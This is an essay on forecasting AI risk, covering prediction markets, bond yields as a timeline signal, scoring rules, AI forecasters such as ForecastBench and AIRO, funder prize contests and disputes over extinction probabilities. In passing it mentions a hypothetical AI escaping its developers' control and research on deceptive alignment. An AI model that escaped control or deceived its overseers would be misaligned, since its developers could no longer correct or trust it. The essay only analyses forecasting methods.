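A prediction market works best when the answer will arrive soon, anyone can check it, and different people hold different pieces of the evidence. Questions about whether an AI safety result will replicate often meet all three conditions. *Replication Markets* (2020) discussed using the method in AI after several reports that researchers couldn't fully reproduce others' published results, including some in reinforcement learning. A replication in AI can take days, whereas some traders in the psychology markets waited years for an answer.

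Sparse autoencoders would have been a good subject for a prediction market. If a market had opened in 2023 on how they would compare with linear probes, it would have rewarded anyone who ran the comparison early, and the field might have had its answer well before 2025. The price alone might not have helped, because enthusiasts for sparse autoencoders would have been trading too.

Prediction markets also suit questions about whether AI will reach a benchmark by a given date. A private bet between two prominent AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how much such a question can settle. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. After long arguments in 2021, they looked for an event on which their forecasts differed and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad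 by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by about 2 to 1. An onlooker who had given the two views equal odds should therefore have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky's. The question was resolved within four years, but the two researchers had found only a modest difference to bet on, even though they expected very different futures.

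Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have soared in popularity and that many of their markets concern science and AI. In one long-running Polymarket series, traders bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a public leaderboard at the end of the month. Such markets attract traders because they settle quickly, but they provide more information about competition between companies than about safety. A safety researcher would learn more from a contract on whether an outside tester will report a particular dangerous ability by a given date.

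### Contracts on extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless to its owner, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar. Its price would be close to zero even if every trader expected extinction, so a low price is not evidence of safety.

The usual fix is to pay the worried person $100 now and have her repay a larger sum later if the world survives. If she puts the risk at 20% and neither side could earn interest on the money, she breaks even by promising $125, since she sees an 80% chance of having to repay it. A sceptic should be happy to lend on those terms.

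Interest affects the terms each side will accept. Suppose both sides could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the bet lasts ten years. A sceptic who sees no risk then wants at least $163 back, and the worried person can promise up to $204. Both would accept any sum in between, so an outsider who sees the agreed sum can infer only roughly what either of them believes.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he put the risk at 50% or more. But repaying double after 13 years is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone with no fear of AI might accept the same terms.

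These bets also require the lender to trust that the borrower will repay, perhaps decades later. A borrower who has to put up collateral until then gains nothing from the arrangement. Because the borrower is the one who fears a catastrophe, the money is useful to her only if she spends it before the date she fears. Someone who already has all the money she wants for the next ten years has little reason to bet, however frightened she is.

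Traders could instead bet on earlier events that would make extinction more likely, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. These contracts can pay the winner, but someone still has to judge how much each event changes the risk of extinction, and the adversarial collaboration found little agreement about that.

### Long waits

Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and will pay out 95 cents on average in ten years. A trader who notices this gap can expect to earn about 0.5% a year by correcting it, which is less than she would earn from a savings account.

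Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if some event happens, and a trader is certain that the probability is 95%. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, she shouldn't pay more than 64 cents for the contract. She also shouldn't bet against it unless the price is above about 97 cents, because that bet also ties up her money. So she will do nothing at any price between 64 and 97 cents. The price could stay in that range for years, and an outsider who read 70 cents as a 70% chance would be badly misled.

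Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on money tied up in bets, as Kalshi has done since 2024. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the trader in this example would buy at any price below 95 cents. An exchange could also hold the stakes in a stock fund, which would appeal to people who would otherwise invest in stocks.

Hanson's other answer is that traders needn't wait for the final settlement. Wegener could have sold his contracts as soon as other geologists took his theory more seriously. Similarly, someone who foresees next year's AI news can profit next year from a contract that pays in 2050. But she profits only if other traders react to the news, and in a market with few traders, they may not.

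### Thin trading

People have good reason to be wary of betting against a stranger, who may know something they don't. In a market without a subsidy, traders as a group can't profit, so cautious people stay out and the price reflects the views of the few who remain.

The logarithmic rule fixes this by letting people trade with the sponsor's program, which will lose money on average to anyone who knows more than the current price reflects. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the program works whether many people trade or only one does, in which case it pays that one forecaster to be accurate.

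But the subsidy has to be large enough to pay for the work. The trader who correctly moved the price from 50% to 60% expected to gain only $2. If an expert needs a day to learn enough to make that correction and wants $500 for the day, b must be about 25,000, and the sponsor could lose about $17,000 on a single question. The replication projects offered much smaller rewards. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave each participant $50 to trade with, and an average of 48 people traded on each study in the first round. Researchers probably took part mainly out of interest, and a field can't rely on that if it opens hundreds of markets.

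### Disputed wording

Traders bet on a contract's exact wording, which may not match what people reading the price want to know. In 2025, people on Polymarket traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July, then argued over whether the jacket he wore to a NATO summit was a suit. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, traders game the resolution rules, which determine how a question is settled.

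AI questions are open to worse disputes because experts disagree about what "general intelligence" and "loss of control" mean. A market can avoid these disputes by using a strict test, but then the price may depend on an unimportant detail. For example, the Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" can't resolve until a single system has learned to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, even if AI has already transformed the economy.

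Organisers could name a judge beforehand and publish the judge's rulings on a dozen hypothetical cases before trading opens. The judge needs to be someone with no stake in the outcome. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, and in March 2025 one holder with about a quarter of the votes helped settle a market on a Ukrainian minerals deal as "yes" although no deal existed. Organisers could also run several contracts with different definitions. If "AI escapes its developers' control" trades at 5% under a strict definition and 30% under a loose one, readers can see that much of the apparent disagreement is about definitions.

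### Manipulation

If funders or governments used market prices to make decisions, somebody would eventually pay to change them. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule with a liquidity parameter of b = 100, pushing a price from 50% to 90% costs $161. If the true chance is 50%, the manipulator expects to lose $51, and the first person to push the price back expects to gain $51. Manipulation therefore gives other traders a financial reason to correct the price, if they are paying attention.

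In 2006, Hanson and two colleagues tested whether manipulation makes prices less accurate, using a laboratory market in which some traders earned a bonus for keeping the price high. The price stayed about as accurate as before, because the other traders knew that manipulators were present and adjusted for them. But in 2025, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported that they had randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, which mainly uses play money, and that part of the effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, which suggests that a small market on a technical alignment question would be among the easiest to manipulate.

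A trader can also change the outcome instead of the price. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation to a leading leaderboard, where it ranked far above the version Meta released to the public. Nobody has shown that Meta did so to win a bet, but any market tied to that leaderboard would have depended on Meta's choice of version. In a replication market, a replicator who had bet against a finding could run the replication carelessly. Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore barred members of the replication team from trading and excluded one who had signed up. Organisers can also limit how much people may stake on results they can influence.

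### Trading by company insiders

The people who know most about when a model will launch, or how it did in a safety test, work for the company that built it. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, but it did not name the person or describe the trades. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a financial analytics firm flagged 77 suspicious positions on events at OpenAI, held by 60 accounts, and that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. These patterns are suspicious but don't prove insider trading, because analysts who search thousands of accounts after an event will find some that were just lucky.

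On 27 May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using the company's unpublished list of the year's top searches to bet on Polymarket. They allege that he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*. Polymarket hid his name but published every trade. BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* describes how an outsider noticed that one account had been right 22 times out of 23 and said publicly that it must belong to someone inside Google.

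Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that betting sites have courted insiders because their trades make prices more informative. If an employee knew that a model had failed a safety test, her bet could warn the public before the company did. But other traders lose what she wins, and if they expect to lose, they will stop trading. Companies may also respond to leaks by telling fewer employees about test results, which would make it harder for safety staff to do their jobs.

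Exchanges and governments are trying to keep insiders from trading. Kalshi gave an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine over about $4,000 of trades, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026, the federal regulator asked for public comments on new rules. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* lists questions that the Google case leaves open, including whether breaking a company's confidentiality policy is enough to make a trade illegal, and how far American regulators can police a foreign exchange used by someone living in Switzerland.

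A company could instead let its employees trade on an internal market and publish the price. Hanson reports that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. An AI company could do the same for questions such as whether its next model will pass an outside safety test. But managers would choose the questions, and they might not want a public price on whether their product is dangerous.

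### Conditional prices and causes

Traders in a conditional market bet on whether one event will happen if another does, and the exchange refunds all bets if the condition isn't met. Someone deciding whether governments should require safety tests might compare the prices of bets on a serious AI accident with and without that requirement. Even when every trader is well informed, this comparison can be wrong about whether the requirement would make an accident more or less likely.

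Suppose there is an even chance that AI will look alarming by 2028, and governments are more likely to require tests if it does:

| | Chance that governments require tests | Chance of an accident with tests | Chance of an accident without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks alarming | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| AI looks harmless | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Tests make an accident less likely in both cases. But if governments require tests, AI probably looks alarming, so the contract on an accident with tests should trade at about 16 cents and the contract without tests at about 9. A minister who attributed the difference in price to the tests would conclude that tests nearly double the danger. Participants in the adversarial collaboration faced the same ambiguity when they estimated the risk under strict AI rules.

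The best fix is to make the decision at random. If governments tossed a coin, their choice wouldn't depend on how alarming AI was, and the difference between the two prices would measure the effect of the tests. Governments won't do this for important laws, but a research funder could make one grant decision in twenty at random, refund the bets on the other nineteen, and make the stakes twenty times as large so that people still had a reason to be accurate.

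*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a replication project that tried something close to this. Researchers bet on 41 results, knowing that the prices would largely decide which ones the organisers would test. The organisers chose the 12 highest-priced results, the 12 lowest-priced, and two at random, which gave every result some chance of selection. Of the 12 highest-priced results, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 lowest-priced.

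Where a lottery is impossible, traders can add conditions. One pair of contracts could apply if AI looks alarming and another if it doesn't, and within each pair the prices above would correctly favour tests. This works only if people think of the right conditions, and each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of contracts. There would soon be too many for human traders to price well, although AI forecasters might cope with many more. The logarithmic rule helps a little, since Hanson proved that a bet on an accident given tests doesn't change the price of a contract on whether the tests happen.

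### Interest rates and AI timelines

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and some economists think they already reveal what investors believe about AI. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in an essay called "AGI and the EMH" (the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information). People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore raise interest rates. In a standard economic model:

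real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they grow richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and expected growth at 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. In early 2023 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%, so Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors didn't expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within 30 years. They added that anyone who disagreed could make money by betting that rates would rise.

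Critics replied that the profit would arrive only if other investors changed their minds while money was still useful. A person who bet correctly could lose money for years while waiting, and might never collect if AI then transformed the world within weeks. Investors may also never have considered the question seriously, in which case bond prices don't reflect any judgement to defer to. Chow and his co-authors could answer that a few well-funded investors who had considered it would be enough to move prices, but those investors would have to risk a great deal on a trade that might take decades to pay off.

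Another objection is that the formula treats everyone as sharing in the growth. Someone who expects AI to take her job in ten years has a reason to save more now, which would lower interest rates. If many people think like her, low rates could be compatible with short timelines.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi reported in 2025 that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. On the same model, yields would have risen if each release were persuading investors that transformative AI was near. But a few releases over two years are a small sample, and yields also respond to government borrowing and central banks.

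Low rates are still some evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth soon, because such growth should raise them a lot. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add only about 2.2 percentage points to the yearly rate in the formula, and long-term real rates have moved by that much in the past for reasons unrelated to AI.

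## Panels, scoring rules, AI forecasters and research norms

Bond investors and prediction-market traders earn money according to what happens, so their prices reveal little about events that are many decades away or that would leave nobody alive to collect the winnings. Other mechanisms don't have to wait for the outcome. Organisers can pay people to predict one another's answers, ask AI models for forecasts, reward arguments that change a funder's mind, or change how researchers report their work. Most of these rely at some point on agreement rather than on the outcome, so an error that everyone shares can be mistaken for knowledge.

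### Scoring questions that never resolve

In 2021 Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. An organiser puts the same question to two panels that can't communicate, and rewards each forecaster for being close to the other panel's median. If a forecaster expects the other panel to work hard on the same evidence, her best guess at its answer is her best guess at the truth. In an experiment on questions whose answers became known, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future.

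Scoring forecasters on how close they come to another panel's median can penalize those who know something that panel doesn't. For example, Dana has found a flaw in a popular safety method and now puts the chance of some AI disaster by 2100 at 30%, but she expects the other panel's median to be 5%. With a squared penalty, she expects to lose 0.0625 points by reporting 30% and nothing by reporting 5%. She therefore expects to earn less by reporting her real estimate, unless she thinks the other panel has found the flaw too.

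The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, treats people like Dana better. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards good predictions, and the other is:

information score = ln(share who gave your answer ÷ share people predicted would give it)

People reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expects her true opinion to be more common than others predict. Prelec proved that answering honestly maximizes a person's expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members differ only in their private evidence. If 100 researchers each predict that 10 of them will put the risk above 10%, and 20 do, Dana and the other 19 each score ln(20/10), or 0.69. The rest each score ln(80/90), or −0.12.

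In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used the same idea to choose answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know the right answer expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Across several sets of questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But a fashionable mistake can also be surprisingly popular. If the other 19 researchers had all read one misleading forum post, and nobody realised how far it had spread, they would earn 0.69 as well.

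A self-resolving market uses its own last price as the outcome. In the version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, people take turns changing the price, and the market may close at random after any turn. The organiser pays most of them by the logarithmic rule, weighting the payments for "yes" and "no" by the closing price. With b at 100, if Dana moves the price from 5% to 30%, she gains $32 if the market closes at 30% and loses $20 if later traders move it back to 5% and it closes there. In theory they won't move it back, because they will infer from her trade that she knows something. If they decide she is a crank and do so anyway, she can lose money even if she was right.

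All three schemes depend heavily on whose answers stand in for the truth. Dana would have more reason to be honest if the organiser scored her against people who had spent a month checking her analysis.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into smaller ones and combine the results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one such system for the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system answered 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the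 best human forecasters*.

The claim that AI has caught up rests largely on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that its method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

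Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected more strongly in *Not So Fast*. It complained that the humans had worked largely alone, although they forecast better in teams. It also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

ForecastBench's organisers give most entrants the market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price and that none did demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most of the apparent skill of the institute's own baseline models on market questions came from the traders' prices. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, those models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would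 have scored about 71 by repeating it.

AI systems and current human forecasters now look close in contests. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people and bots enter each season. The developer of the winning system had spent under 150 hours on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

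Some of the other evidence for parity comes from tests on past events, where a system may accidentally find the answer online. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has tested parity rigorously enough to rule out such leaks or chance. The live contests avoid leaks, and they make it likely that the best systems are about as good as top humans on questions that close within months. They provide no evidence about questions that close in 2050.

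### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI models about those distant questions too. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each of four leading models does its own research every week and submits probabilities with short reasons. AIRO reports the median. The first results were higher than those of the institute's human panel, which had answered similar questions a few months earlier:

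| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The Forecasting Research Institute picks the highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, one from each model family. At launch, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to share more mistakes than four human forecasters with different training would.

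Replacing a model could also change AIRO's weekly figure without any new evidence. If the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%, replacing Opus 5 with a new model that forecast 7.5% would raise the median from 6% to 7.25%, even though no model's forecast had changed. The institute could separate the effect of replacements from that of updates by running each retired model alongside its replacement for a few months.

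The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those and might learn something about the larger ones. The smaller disasters include losses of 100,000 lives or $220 billion. If they turned out much rarer or more common than AIRO predicted, that would be a reason to distrust its forecasts of larger disasters. Accurate forecasts of the smaller ones would be a weaker reason to trust those forecasts, since in the 2022 tournament participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

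### Conditional questions and shared models

Governments and funders mostly want to know what will happen if they take a particular action, and AI forecasters have been worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that the models did significantly worse. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters. The same caution applies to AIRO's finding that the models' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high conditional on faster AI progress than they had forecast.

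AI may eventually separate causes from coincidences better than markets do, because it can handle many more combinations of conditions. The institute's researchers are testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game. They can replay a saved game with one decision changed to see what difference it makes, whereas nobody can replay history to see what difference a law made.

Humans and models are both weak at forecasting AI progress, which they have repeatedly underestimated. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to assume short timelines doesn't fix this, because the model then raises all its AI estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

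Cheap, accurate AI forecasts would create a different danger, because a whole field may consult the same few. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that traders already use AI forecasts and that one company has worked for the British government. For example, 1,000 researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are together worth about ten independent people. Suppose each moves halfway towards one model's estimate. If the model is about as accurate as a typical researcher and its errors are unrelated to theirs, every researcher becomes more accurate. But the group is now worth fewer than four independent people, because the model's error is in everyone's answer and doesn't average out.

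The group would gain if the model were much more accurate than its members. In this example, the variance of its errors would have to be below about 30% of a typical researcher's. Its errors would also have to be unrelated to theirs, which is doubtful if it learned about AI risk from the same forum posts. In that case, a researcher who treats its answer as a second opinion may be counting her colleagues' views again.

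Adding more models helps only if they are good and differ from one another. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points a question, far more than the best ten did. Researchers can keep their own estimates independent by writing them down before they ask a model. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts by AI systems from three companies alongside separate forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the AI systems' reasons.

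### AI help in an adversarial collaboration

A language model can also help people find out what they disagree about. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of psychologists about how people judge crowds of faces. They disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces even more when the minority in the crowd is also a minority where they live.

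The researchers used language models to extract each camp's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. People from the two camps then refined the drafts into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the two ethnicities matched. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

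The 2023 collaboration on AI risk ended with no such convergence, but the difference shouldn't be credited to the language models. The psychologists had a question that an experiment could answer within the project, and Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. They suggest only that AI can reduce the work and make the process seem fairer. In a dispute about AI risk, that appearance of fairness could mislead, because a model may describe the disagreement in terms that favour one side, and the company that built it has a stake in the answer. Each side could guard against this by correcting the model's summary of its own position before anyone designs a test.

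### Paying for arguments that change minds

Funders can pay for analysis that changes their own views. In 2022 the Future Fund, which FTX's founder financed, published an estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. FTX collapsed before the fund had awarded these prizes.

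Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran an AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote about either the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 or the chance that, if it arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of the funder's employees judged how much each essay informed their thinking. They gave two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000.

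"AGI and the EMH", the essay about interest rates, won one first prize. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk from historical comparisons. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes. Most of the winners argued that AI was less dangerous, or AGI further away, than many people in the field expected.

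Open Philanthropy deserves credit for rewarding criticism of beliefs on which it was spending heavily. But it said that a prize didn't mean it agreed with the essay, and it didn't publish the judges' probabilities from before and after the contest. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the essays changed anyone's mind.

The Future Fund's terms were easier to check but gave entrants a reason to exaggerate. An excellent argument for lowering the estimate from 15% to 10% would have earned nothing, while a flashy one that moved the judges to 2% would have earned $1.5 million. Both contests also depended on what the judges found persuasive, and judges who choose the most convincing of many essays tend to pick some whose flaws they have missed. A funder could record its estimates before reading, pay critics to attack the winning essays, and publish its estimates again a year later.

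### Norms for reporting research

Better ways of combining beliefs can't make up for poor published evidence. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety papers, which reviewers would score on a three-level scale. One principle calls for independent verification and another for a structured account of what remains uncertain. Researchers could choose among four levels of disclosure when publishing everything would be dangerous or reveal company secrets. The code is meant to make the evidence for a safety claim easier to inspect, not to certify that a system is safe.

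So far, Navaie has shown mainly that people can apply the code consistently. In an audit of eight papers, he reports a kappa of 0.79 for agreement between coders, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. He hasn't shown that high-scoring papers are more likely to be right. His pilot of ten papers also suggests that authors could easily satisfy a rule without changing much. Nine discussed their limitations in more than boilerplate terms, but in the audit, structured accounts of uncertainty scored near zero. He also expects a laboratory that adopts burdensome rules on its own to fall behind, so journals or funders may have to require them of everyone.

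Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, has a longer record. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that 96% of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, but that probably can't explain the whole gap.

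AI researchers particularly need preregistration because they can rerun an experiment in minutes with a different prompt. If each prompt has a 5% chance of making a harmless model look deceptive, someone who tries 20 prompts has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. A useful plan would therefore name the prompts, the model version and the number of attempts. Someone still has to compare the plan with the paper. In 2024 a journal retracted a much-praised study of how rigorous methods make findings replicable, partly because it described analyses as preregistered when they weren't.

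Replication is a stronger check than preregistration, because a preregistered experiment can still be badly designed. Funders could set aside part of each grant for a second team to try to reproduce the main result, preferably with a different method.

### Expert panels and syntheses

Policymakers seldom read individual papers and depend on panels to summarise them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, published in June 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers used the Delphi method, with three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

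These figures aren't directly comparable with AIRO's 0.47% for the same year, because the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, while AIRO required the deaths of 10% of humanity. A few bad cyberattacks could meet the MIT definition. The probabilities for the 18 risks are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%, but one attack on a power grid could count under several headings.

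The panel didn't agree about what mattered most, a disagreement that headlines about what "experts warn" leave out. When each expert named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised them. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same account of the facts.

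It reports disagreement openly. On loss of control over AI, the 2025 edition said that some experts thought it implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That description would be true whether 5% or 50% of experts thought it likely. Readers also can't tell which evidence divides the experts, so they can't work out who should change their mind when new results appear.

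In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet agree on how to estimate them. The panel stated this omission, but anyone who quoted only the range left out one of the more worrying possibilities. A synthesis of AI research could reduce this problem by reporting how many contributors hold each view and including a short statement from each minority about what would change its mind.

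### Whether to put a number on extinction

Numerical forecasts would make disagreements clearer, but it is debatable whether numerical estimates of extinction risk mean anything. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes aggregate forecasts because some differ by more than a factor of ten. Its author trusts none of them as much as his own estimate.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters lack a sound basis for estimating the risk, which is a deeper problem than their disagreement. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from similar drivers' records, and scientists can use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Extinction by AI has no comparable record, and nobody has a similar theory of how people will build advanced AI or lose control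 of it. Forecasters must therefore rely on subjective judgement, which a government can't easily justify to people whose freedom it restricts. The essay isn't a criticism of forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and values its work.

Even a good forecasting record may not show whether a forecaster's very low probabilities are accurate. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Probably none will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if 1% were right, so her record would hardly show whether she was wrong by a factor of 10,000. It would take about 300 such events to make her error fairly clear.

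Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants experts who give a probability of catastrophe to also state how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. These two added numbers would show how much is unknown. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at least two do not. Someone could reasonably guess a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but that figure doesn't show that the other three sides are unknown.

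He shows that two groups like those in the 2023 collaboration could agree about the first of these and still be far apart:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

If the groups thought like this, they should stop arguing about the case for catastrophe and discuss the case against it. But these numbers are only an illustration, because nobody asked the participants. The answers are also hard to combine. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and consider everything else unknown, their combined support for it is 32%. If they count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, the same rule gives 4%. Lohn admits that different rules can give strange results and that people have had less practice with such numbers than with probabilities. Also,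 no later event could show that "99.8% unknown" had been wrong.

His two extra questions are worth asking even without the arithmetic. They make experts describe their evidence, so colleagues can check it, and they show when an estimate of 10% means "I have little idea".

Defenders of probabilities reply that decision-makers can't avoid them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. A minister who rejects a safety law because the danger is remote has estimated the danger, whether or not he writes down a number. Writing it down lets others ask where it came from.

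Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers starts useful conversations. He describes planners at a computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering what kinds of computer people would buy. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known to prepare for laptops. A 10% estimate for extinction similarly leaves out how it would happen and what would prevent it.

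A decision often depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a government values avoiding catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or roughly nine years of world output, and a programme would reduce the risk by a fifth. The programme is worthwhile at a cost of $1 trillion if the risk is above 0.5%, and at $100 billion if the risk is above 0.05%. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, so the two groups would disagree about the programme at $1 trillion but should both support it at $100 billion. This assumes they agree that it would reduce the risk by a fifth, and nobody has a validated method for estimating that either.
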